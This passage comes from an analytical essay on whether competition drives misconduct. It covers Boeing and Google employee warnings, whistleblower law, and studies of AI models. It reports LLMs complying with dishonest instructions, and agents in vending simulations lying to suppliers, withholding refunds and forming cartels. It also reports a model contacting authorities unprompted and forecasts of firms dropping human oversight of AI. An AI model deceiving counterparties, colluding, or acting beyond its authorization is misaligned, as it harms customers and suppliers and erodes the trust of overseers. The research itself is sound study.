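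Some employees had raised concerns before the crashes. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the program to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Production continued, and Pierson retired that August. His warning was about the factory, so following it would not have fixed MCAS.

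After the second crash, the engineer Curtis Ewbank filed an internal complaint alleging that managers had rejected a safety system because of its cost and the pilot training it might require.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who helped certify its planes on behalf of the FAA. According to congressional investigators, 39% of those who answered perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

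John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, said that his managers pressed him not to document defects and that faulty parts had gone missing. An FAA review in 2017 confirmed that Boeing could not locate at least 53 such parts. Barnett retired that year and filed a retaliation complaint, which Boeing contested. He died by suicide in March 2024, during a week when he was giving evidence in the case.

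In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA then limited how many 737s Boeing could build. Employees submitted more than six times as many reports to Boeing's internal safety program in the first two months of 2024 as in the same months of 2023. The increase may mean that they trusted the program more, that the accident had alarmed them, or that managers were encouraging reports.

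Competition with Airbus explains Boeing's hurry and its reluctance to require training. But Boeing had the money to act on its employees' warnings, since it spent over $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. Employees mostly took their concerns to managers who were responsible for costs and deadlines and could ignore the warnings. Reports raise the chance of detection only if they reach someone with the power to intervene. The FAA had that power but used it fully only after people had died or nearly died.

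### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage, in a program called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

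The protest had several advantages. Skilled AI researchers were scarce, and employees could tell from the contract what their work was for. Giving in also cost the company little, since the initial contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million and the company earned over $30 billion that year. But the Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers, including Palantir, so the protest mainly changed who did the work.

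In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then employees were in a weaker position to object. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with Israel. The executives may also have changed their minds about national security, as others in the industry did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

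Companies that set limits can lose business. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. It left out Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

### Legal protection

American law protects some employees who refuse or report, but the rules differ by industry.

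| Law | Who it covers | What it protects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 | Truck drivers and some other transport workers | Refusing to drive illegally or in dangerous conditions, and reporting violations | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage serious risks at developers of the most capable AI models | Reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law | In force since January 2026 |
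| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Reporting security weaknesses, violations of federal law and serious dangers | Pending in Congress |

The trucking law bars a carrier from firing a driver for refusing a trip that would break a safety rule. It also protects a driver who refuses out of a reasonable fear of serious injury, if the driver has asked the carrier to fix the danger.

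Enforcing this right can take years. In January 2009 the trucker Alphonse Maddin was stranded in freezing weather with a broken heater and a trailer whose brakes had frozen. His employer, TransAm, told him to wait or to drag the trailer. He unhitched it and drove to safety, and TransAm fired him. A federal appeals court upheld his claim in 2016.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act described in the previous section, bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But its own protections do not cover an engineer who notices a danger outside their duties, and it offers no reward for reporting. Other state whistleblower rules may still apply if the engineer reports a violation of the law.

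The federal government may also weaken it. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential order directed agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill that would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It is unclear whether the suspension would include protections for employees.

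The proposed federal act would cover more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised more oversight of technology companies. This may help the bill, but a Republican wrote it and its passage is uncertain under either party.

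### Warnings from AI laboratories

AI employees often object to conduct that breaks no law. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a public letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because many of the risks that worried them were still unregulated.

Contracts can also keep former employees quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the restriction.

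Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling highly advanced AI, resigned that May and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. Outsiders learn from such departures, as they did from the employees' letter of July 2026, and the company loses expertise. Departures can also remove the people most likely to object to the next decision, as in the laboratory market, where less scrupulous workers took the harmful jobs.

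### When AI systems do the work

An AI system does not need a higher wage to do objectionable work, and it cannot resign. Whether it refuses depends on how its developers trained it and on its instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a series of experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

They first looked at the people who give the instructions. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so lying paid. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a machine, their honesty depended on how they had to instruct it:

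| How participants instructed the machine | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A manager who tells an AI system to maximize profit can similarly benefit from misconduct without ever asking for it.

Köbis and colleagues then had participants write instructions in ordinary language and gave them to human agents and AI models. The human agents earned a bonus for doing as they were told. A second task involved declaring income subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. The results for fully dishonest instructions appear in Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*:

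| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also complied with most fully dishonest requests. In the die-roll tests with all four models, compliance was 79% for Llama and 98% for the others.

The researchers tried adding warnings, either in a model's general instructions or at the end of the user's request. A specific ban on misreporting die rolls reduced compliance with requests to cheat more than a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. The ban worked best at the end of the user's request, where it cut the odds of compliance by about 99%. A model that otherwise complied 95% of the time would then comply about 13% of the time. But a firm that wants its AI to cheat will not add such a ban, and nobody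 can write one in advance for every kind of misconduct.

These figures may not apply to the models that firms use now, because all four models date from 2023 and 2024 and developers have changed their training since then. The human figures may also be too favorable, because the participants risked only a small bonus, while an employee who refuses may lose their job. The gap between people and AI could therefore be smaller in a real workplace.

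Competition could make the problem worse if customers prefer dishonest agents. In another of the experiments, participants who chose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest ones. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If businesses choose AI systems the same way, a developer whose models refuse too often may lose customers to one whose models comply.

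### Whether AI systems should report wrongdoing

An AI system that handles a company's accounts or maintenance records might notice misconduct that each employee sees only in part. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that since it is reasonable to use AI in auditing, it is also reasonable to use it for whistleblowing, though developers would first have to build systems that recognize when their work may be illegal or unethical. A firm could not threaten such a system with dismissal, but it could switch to one that does not report misconduct.

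The main objection to AI systems reporting wrongdoing is that they make mistakes and often lack context. Fraud is rare, so even an accurate system may produce many more false reports than correct ones. Sending every report to the police would harm innocent people and make the real cases harder to find. A user could also give the system forged documents to make it accuse a rival.

In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press when it had access to email and encountered apparent serious wrongdoing. The principles that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 let the model refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but tell it not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization for now. Anthropic's stated reasons are that the model's judgment is imperfect and that institutions to handle such reports are lacking.

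The law has not settled who would be responsible when an AI system reports wrongdoing automatically. *Whistleblowing and the machine* asks whether European whistleblower protections cover an engineer who sets up such a system, and who is liable if it wrongly discloses confidential information. One compromise is for the AI to report only to a person with the authority to investigate, such as an independent director or an outside auditor. This reduces the harm from false alarms, but Boeing's employees also reported their concerns internally, so the recipient must be free to act against the managers who run the system.

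## AI agents running businesses in simulated markets

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email and web search. An agent told to make money may cut corners that its owner never mentioned. The profit goal alone can explain this when the agent has no rivals, but if it misbehaves more when it has them, competition probably contributes.

### Vending-Bench and its Arena

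In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and tries to make a profit. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

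The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and the agent's instructions state that nothing else counts. Honesty therefore raises the score only if it makes money.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, but they can also email, trade and make agreements. Andon Labs scores each agent separately.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models that each ran alone six times and then competed against each other in four Arena games. The last two rows of the table add models from an earlier round in July. The Arena results for those models come from the Japanese site TechFeed.

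| Model | Developer | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | About $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 | About $7,400 | −23% |

All five models made less money when they had rivals, as Shleifer assumes. The income channel has no obvious counterpart here, because an agent has no income of its own to spend on ethical conduct.

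### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with about $8,017, well ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. reports that Claude offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to the website Claude World, the model's review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It told one that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them and got a 40% discount, but it was also buying from their competitors. It invented quotes from other suppliers, offering chips for 50 to 80 cents.

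These incidents appear to come from runs without rivals. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 also persuaded all three of its competitors to join a price-fixing cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

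Price-fixing is illegal and costs customers money, but it does not fit Shleifer's argument that price pressure makes firms cut corners. The agents had a reason to form a cartel because competition was reducing their profits, but a cartel removes that pressure.

### Later models

Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and had dropped their other deceptive practices. The next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to deception and lied to a supplier about a competing quote. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices.

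Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this does not explain the whole gap, since it also proposed coordination in a larger share of its emails.

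Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, broke one. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over the six games. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model may be honest with its users and still lie to a simulated wholesaler.

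By September, Opus 5.5 had stopped colluding. It considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea every time, but it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00 without success. It then told a second supplier that it already paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which cut the cost of a soda by 26%.

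Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes ordinary memory errors. By that standard, Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals. When suppliers sent it the same order twice, it did not tell them, and it recorded this in its notes as a policy. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

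The most profitable model, GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, averaged $15,515 when it ran alone, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Opus 5.5 lied and earned much less. An agent can therefore do well in this simulation without deceiving anyone. But Astra may be better at the rest of the job, and it might have earned even more by lying. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without permission to bluff.

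These differences also suggest that training matters a great deal. All the models had the same goal, but some lied and others did not, and successive models from the same company behaved differently.

### What competition adds

Agents lied to suppliers and withheld refunds even when they had no rivals. The soda quote and several of Grok's lies come from runs in which each model operated alone, so the profit goal was enough to produce them. Press reports can obscure this. TechRepublic, for example, says Opus 5 made its $11,182 while competing, although the model earned it alone.

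An agent can form cartels, break truces and give competitors bad advice only when it has rivals. These behaviors show that competition creates new opportunities for misconduct, but not that it makes an agent more willing to take the opportunities it already had. To test that, researchers would have to compare how often the same model lies to suppliers when it runs a business alone and when it competes in the Arena, under otherwise identical instructions.

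The instructions have varied. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published safety tests, quotes an Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. This threat resembles the survival channel, but it might itself make a model behave worse, even if no rival ever cut its prices.

### How far the simulation resembles a real market

The models sometimes identify their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. But it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", though later in the same run it considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, but warns against reading too much into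 one evaluation.

The prompts may also invite ruthless behavior, since some versions told the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance. An honest person can bluff in a board game, and an agent that treats the task as a game might likewise treat real suppliers differently. But real owners also give blunt instructions about profit, and a developer that relies on a model's own ethics needs those ethics to hold up when the owner does not mention them.

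Misconduct also carries unusually little risk in the simulation. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the influences on sales, but not the agent's record on refunds. Simulated customers cannot sue, and the simulated year ends before a bad reputation could ruin the business. In the formula from section 1, an agent that withholds a $3.50 refund saves $3.50 and faces an expected penalty close to zero. A seller that depends on repeat customers would face a larger penalty. The results are therefore most relevant to businesses whose customers rarely come back or complain to anyone with power over the seller.

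The number of runs is also small. On the public leaderboard, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (±$2,094) over five runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 (±$1,181). These figures don't establish which model is better at business. The examples of misconduct show that a model is capable of it, but there are too few runs to measure precisely how often it happens.

### A real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small, real shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude had tools for taking notes and searching the web.

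The shop lost money at first, mainly because of discounts and other mistakes, according to IntuitionLabs. It did better in a second phase, but Anthropic had changed several things at once, so it is unclear which changes helped. In a similar test at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. That business failed.

Andon Labs also installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and people helped with physical tasks for a fee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the agents showed poor business judgment and made no meaningful profit.

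These agents mostly harmed their own businesses, often to the benefit of customers, whereas Opus 4.6 kept money it had promised to return. This may be because the real shops used older, less capable models, or because they served friendly office workers, who could talk an agent into a discount and had no serious competitor to turn to. The real shops show that AI agents in 2025 were not yet good at business, but not whether a 2026 model would lie to a real wholesaler.

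### Training on what audiences prefer

Competition could also affect a model before anyone puts it to work, if companies train their models on whatever sells best. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this in three simulated markets: sales, elections and social media. Their method works as follows:

1. A model receives a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and writes two messages based on it.
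2. Twenty simulated people, all played by the AI model GPT-4o mini but with different personalities, choose the message they prefer.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that most of them chose and discard the other.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou tried both methods on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Then they had each trained model compete against its original version for the audience's approval.

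To measure deception, GPT-4o compared each message with its source text and judged whether the message misrepresented it. The results of three rounds of these checks were averaged, and people verified the method's accuracy. The table shows the results of training with text feedback. A 50% win rate would mean that training made no difference to the model's success.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
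|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but usually from a low level. The number of misleading sales pitches from Llama rose by 14%, or about three more in a test set of 1,024 products with one pitch each. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation nearly tripled, rising by about 32 in 1,024.

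Some of the study's headline figures combine results from different experiments. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the basic training method and the rise from text feedback. With the basic method, Llama gained 6.3% in sales and misleading pitches rose by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Matching the figures correctly does not reverse the main finding, but it shows a smaller rise in deception alongside the sales gain.

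Two of the results also suggest that success does not always depend on deception. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation fell by 29%. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions written by the trained and original versions of Llama. The participants preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive. It does not show that people fell for false claims, because most of those pitches were not deceptive.

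The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. The simulated audience judged only the messages, whereas a real buyer might return the watch case if it turned out to be plastic. This fits the scenario in Dewatripont and Tirole's model where misconduct is profitable because buyers do not detect the deception.

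Every message had a rival, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of learning to please an audience. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' reactions might get the same result. The experiment also had no prices, so it does not test whether firms drop safeguards to match a cheaper competitor.

The study is better evidence about whether models follow a stated rule when training rewards only success. El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful, but most became less truthful as they became more persuasive. A company that trains its advertising model on sales could therefore end up with more false claims even if its managers forbid them, unless it also checks the messages against the facts and excludes false ones from training.

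## Whether competition would favor AI-run firms that spend less on oversight

In an AI-run firm, AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns the firm. Such a firm can save money by cutting oversight, meaning people who check what the AI does and can correct or stop it. Several writers expect competition to favor firms that cut oversight, even if most owners would rather keep it. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the economy they are forecasting does not exist yet.

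### The forecasts

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines companies that check their AI systems' work carefully at first. After months or years without finding anything to correct, they remove the checks to save money. They then give the systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to their competitors.

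He also expects looser rules to win. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. Even if the rival's AI rarely breaks the law, it has every legal option and some illegal ones, so it should earn more on average. The vending-machine simulations only weakly support this, because the most profitable model was one that Andon Labs never saw lie.

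In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines what such firms might do collectively. Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends decisions, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they form a self-sufficient "production web." Auditors learn little from its records, and the companies are hard to sue because they supply people with plentiful cheap goods. They keep maximizing production and eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water.

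The least convincing step in the argument is the companies' change of purpose. If each firm's AI served its shareholders, it would have no reason to sacrifice their drinking water to expand production. One possible answer is that the loss of oversight causes the change. Boards might stop meeting with their AI managers because the meetings slow the company down and rivals have already dropped them. The AI would then make more and more decisions without finding out what its owners want.

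In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster business decisions than people, so companies that keep strict human oversight would face a "significant competitive disadvantage". They also argue that economies serve human needs partly because firms depend on human workers, who can strike or refuse a job. A harmful business staffed by AI would not face that resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

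### What selection requires

Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Applied to oversight, they are:

- **Variation.** Some firms check their AI systems more than others.
- **Retention.** A firm's practice persists from year to year, or other firms copy it.
- **Differential fitness.** The practice affects how fast a firm grows or whether it survives.

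Nobody has to intend the result. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. For oversight it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

A firm reviews a share *z* of its tasks and grows by a factor *w* in a year, and Δz is the change in the firm's own *z*. A bar or an E marks an average across firms, weighted by their size at the start. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if firms that review more grow more slowly.

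Suppose two firms start at the same size. Over a year, one reviews every task and grows by 5%, while the other reviews a tenth of its tasks and grows by 30%. The share of tasks reviewed across the market falls from 55% to about 50%, although neither firm has changed its practice. The covariance term measures this shift, which works like a mild form of the survival channel. The other term measures the effect of firms changing their own practice, for example by copying a rival or, as in the income channel, because their owners feel less able to afford care.

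In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that meeting Lewontin's conditions proves little. Animal breeding meets them too, yet it produces docile animals because people choose which ones reproduce. Companies and customers also choose which AI systems to keep, and they may prefer obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

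The comparison with breeding is a good reply to Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will become selfish, but it works less well against the claim that competition favors firms that spend less on oversight. Breeders select for what they want, and buyers do the same. A buyer who wants a low price will choose the firm that skips review if the harm falls on someone else.

### What a firm saves by cutting review

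How much a firm gains by cutting oversight depends on what review costs and who pays for the mistakes. Suppose a task costs $2 in computing and $8 in human review. One task in 1,000 causes $20,000 of harm, an average of $20 a task, and review catches 90% of the harmful tasks. If the firm pays for the harm, its expected cost is $12 a task with review and $22 without. If others pay for the harm, the firm's cost is $10 with review and $2 without, so cutting review gives it a cost advantage over firms that keep it.

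| | Firm's cost per task | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every task | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Reviews a tenth of its tasks | 2.8 | 18.2 | 21 |

Society is better off by 9 a task with full review. But a firm that pays for none of the harm saves 7.2 a task by reviewing only a tenth. If the firm bears a share *s* of the harm, cutting review is cheaper whenever

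2.8 + 18.2*s* < 10 + 2*s*,

which is true if *s* is below 7.2/16.2, or 44%. The threshold would be the same if the firm reviewed half its tasks or none. Each review costs 8 and prevents expected harm of 18, so it pays only for a firm that bears at least 8/18 of the harm.

These figures are hypothetical, and the threshold depends heavily on how serious the harm is. If a harmful task caused 200,000 in damage, review would save money for any firm that bore more than 4.4% of it. If the damage were 5,000, review would cost more than all the damage it prevented, including the damage borne by others.

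In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a general model of the same conflict. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but verifying the result takes human time, which limits how far the cost of verification can fall. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a firm profits by using AI without verification and leaves others with the risk. They expect the number of such tasks to grow.

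### What changes when AI runs the firm

Firms run by people also save money by cutting review, but AI could make the resulting price difference much larger in percentage terms. The next table keeps the cost of review at 8 and varies the cost of the work, starting with a human worker who costs 40 a task.

| Cost of the work | Total with full review | Total with a tenth reviewed | Extra cost of full review |
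|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 40.8 | 18% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 257% |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 1 | 720% |

A careful firm with loyal customers might be able to charge 18% more, but probably not several times as much. But the saving is 7.2 in every row, so the threshold stays at 44%. If the law already makes firms bear more than that share of the harm, cheaper computing gives them no new reason to cut review.

Review may become more expensive. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by doing it, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the future supply of experts who can check AI. If the cost of review rose from 8 to 12, a firm would have to bear 67% of the harm for review to break even.

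Practices would also spread faster among AI-run firms. To imitate a rival's workforce, a company has to hire and train people, but it can copy an AI system exactly, including its settings for when to ask a person for approval. Careful procedures would be as easy to copy as lax ones, so exact copying would speed up selection without determining whether it favors less oversight.

Another difference can be inferred from Shleifer's argument, though nobody has tested the inference. Like the agents in the vending-machine simulations, an AI manager with a fixed objective has no income of its own. If it is told to review every task, it will do so until the money runs out. If it is told only to make a profit, it will cut unprofitable review even in a very good year. The income channel may therefore be missing, which leaves the survival channel. The manager's scruples would not weaken when profits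 fall or strengthen when they rise. Human owners could restore the income channel by rewriting the instructions when profits fall.

### Code review at a software company

The best evidence that human review becomes a bottleneck comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the company accepts it.

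The developers reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
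| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human review may have been catching few problems, in which case dropping it was not cutting corners.

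But these measures could easily miss rare, serious failures, as He and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, a fall in human review from 89% to 68% of tasks would nearly double the expected harm, from 4.0 to 7.8 per task. Even then, fewer than one task in 2,500 would do any harm, too few to noticeably affect the overall rate of reversals.

The pressure in the study came from a target that management had set, so the study does not show that competition caused the change. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models a similar pressure, in which people face a penalty if their output falls below the average. In the model's equilibrium, everyone produces the same amount, so nobody incurs the penalty, but the fear of it leads them to rely on AI more than is good for them collectively.

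### Liability and insurance

Making firms pay for the harm they cause gives them a direct financial reason to review tasks. In the example, a firm that bears more than 44% of the cost of that harm will review every task out of self-interest.

For liability to work, victims must notice the harm, prove who caused it and collect the money. If they succeed in 60% of cases and recover 70% of their losses in those cases, the firm bears 42% of the harm, which is just too little to make review worthwhile. The firm must also be able to pay. A firm with only 5,000 in assets can lose at most a quarter of the 20,000, so it will still skip review.

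Compulsory insurance can cover the harm that small firms cannot pay for, but it encourages care only if the insurer can see how much each firm reviews. Suppose insurers cover all the harm and charge premiums equal to the expected claims:

| | Full review | A tenth reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost when the premium matches its own risk | 12 | 21 |
| Firm's cost when both pay the average premium of 10.1 | 20.1 | 12.9 |

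With a single premium for everyone, victims receive compensation but the careless firm keeps its whole advantage.

A firm could show that it is careful by promising to pay customers more than they lose if something goes wrong, since a careless firm could not afford to keep that promise. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models such promises for human oversight under European law. In the model, a promise to cover only the actual loss never distinguishes careful providers from careless ones, so telling them apart depends on whether courts will enforce a larger sum. If insurers withdraw for long enough, the arrangement can collapse, and it does not recover when they return.

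The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in October 2025 (*Insuring the Fallback*, 2026), so people harmed by AI must rely on other laws. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, each such system will need oversight by people who understand it and can override it.

That rule is common, but a firm could formally comply by employing a reviewer who has no time to think. According to a legal analysis cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), this person risks becoming a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The uncommented approvals at the software company suggest how human review can become superficial even when the reviewers remain.

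### Audits and the firm's own losses

Customers have a strong reason to demand review if they suffer the harm themselves. In the example, if both firms sell at cost, a customer who bears all the harm loses a total of 12 per task with the careful firm and 21 with the careless one, even though the careful firm charges more. A bank that is liable to its own clients might therefore require its AI suppliers to pass an audit.

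Such audits need readable records and auditors who do not depend on the supplier for their fees, as in the Gujarat trial. AI systems can log every decision, which could make an AI-run firm easier to audit than an ordinary one. In Critch's story, audits fail because the companies stop using currencies that leave a paper trail. Customers and regulators would therefore have to insist on records while they still have the power to do so. Even good audits may not help people who are not customers, such as a pedestrian injured by an AI-run delivery company.

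Review can also pay for itself by protecting the firm. If mistakes mostly ruin the firm's own stock or drive away its clients, it may bear well over 44% of the harm even without any law. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become one of a company's most defensible advantages, because all its rivals can buy cheap AI output but few can guarantee that it is right.

This works best if mistakes appear quickly and often. In the example, a firm that drops review entirely has a 61% chance of completing 500 tasks without doing any harm, and it may then conclude that review was a waste of money. The companies Hendrycks describes make the same error when they treat a long period without incidents as proof that nobody needs to check.

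### AI that checks AI

Cheaper checking may be the most promising answer because it reduces what a firm can save by being careless. Suppose an AI checker costs 0.5 per task and flags 5% of tasks for human review, which adds an average of 0.4 per task. The result depends on how many of the harmful tasks the checker flags.

| Method | Firm's cost per task | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society |
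|---|---|---|---|
| People review every task | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| The checker flags 80% of harmful tasks | 2.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| The checker flags 20% of harmful tasks | 2.9 | 16.4 | 19.3 |

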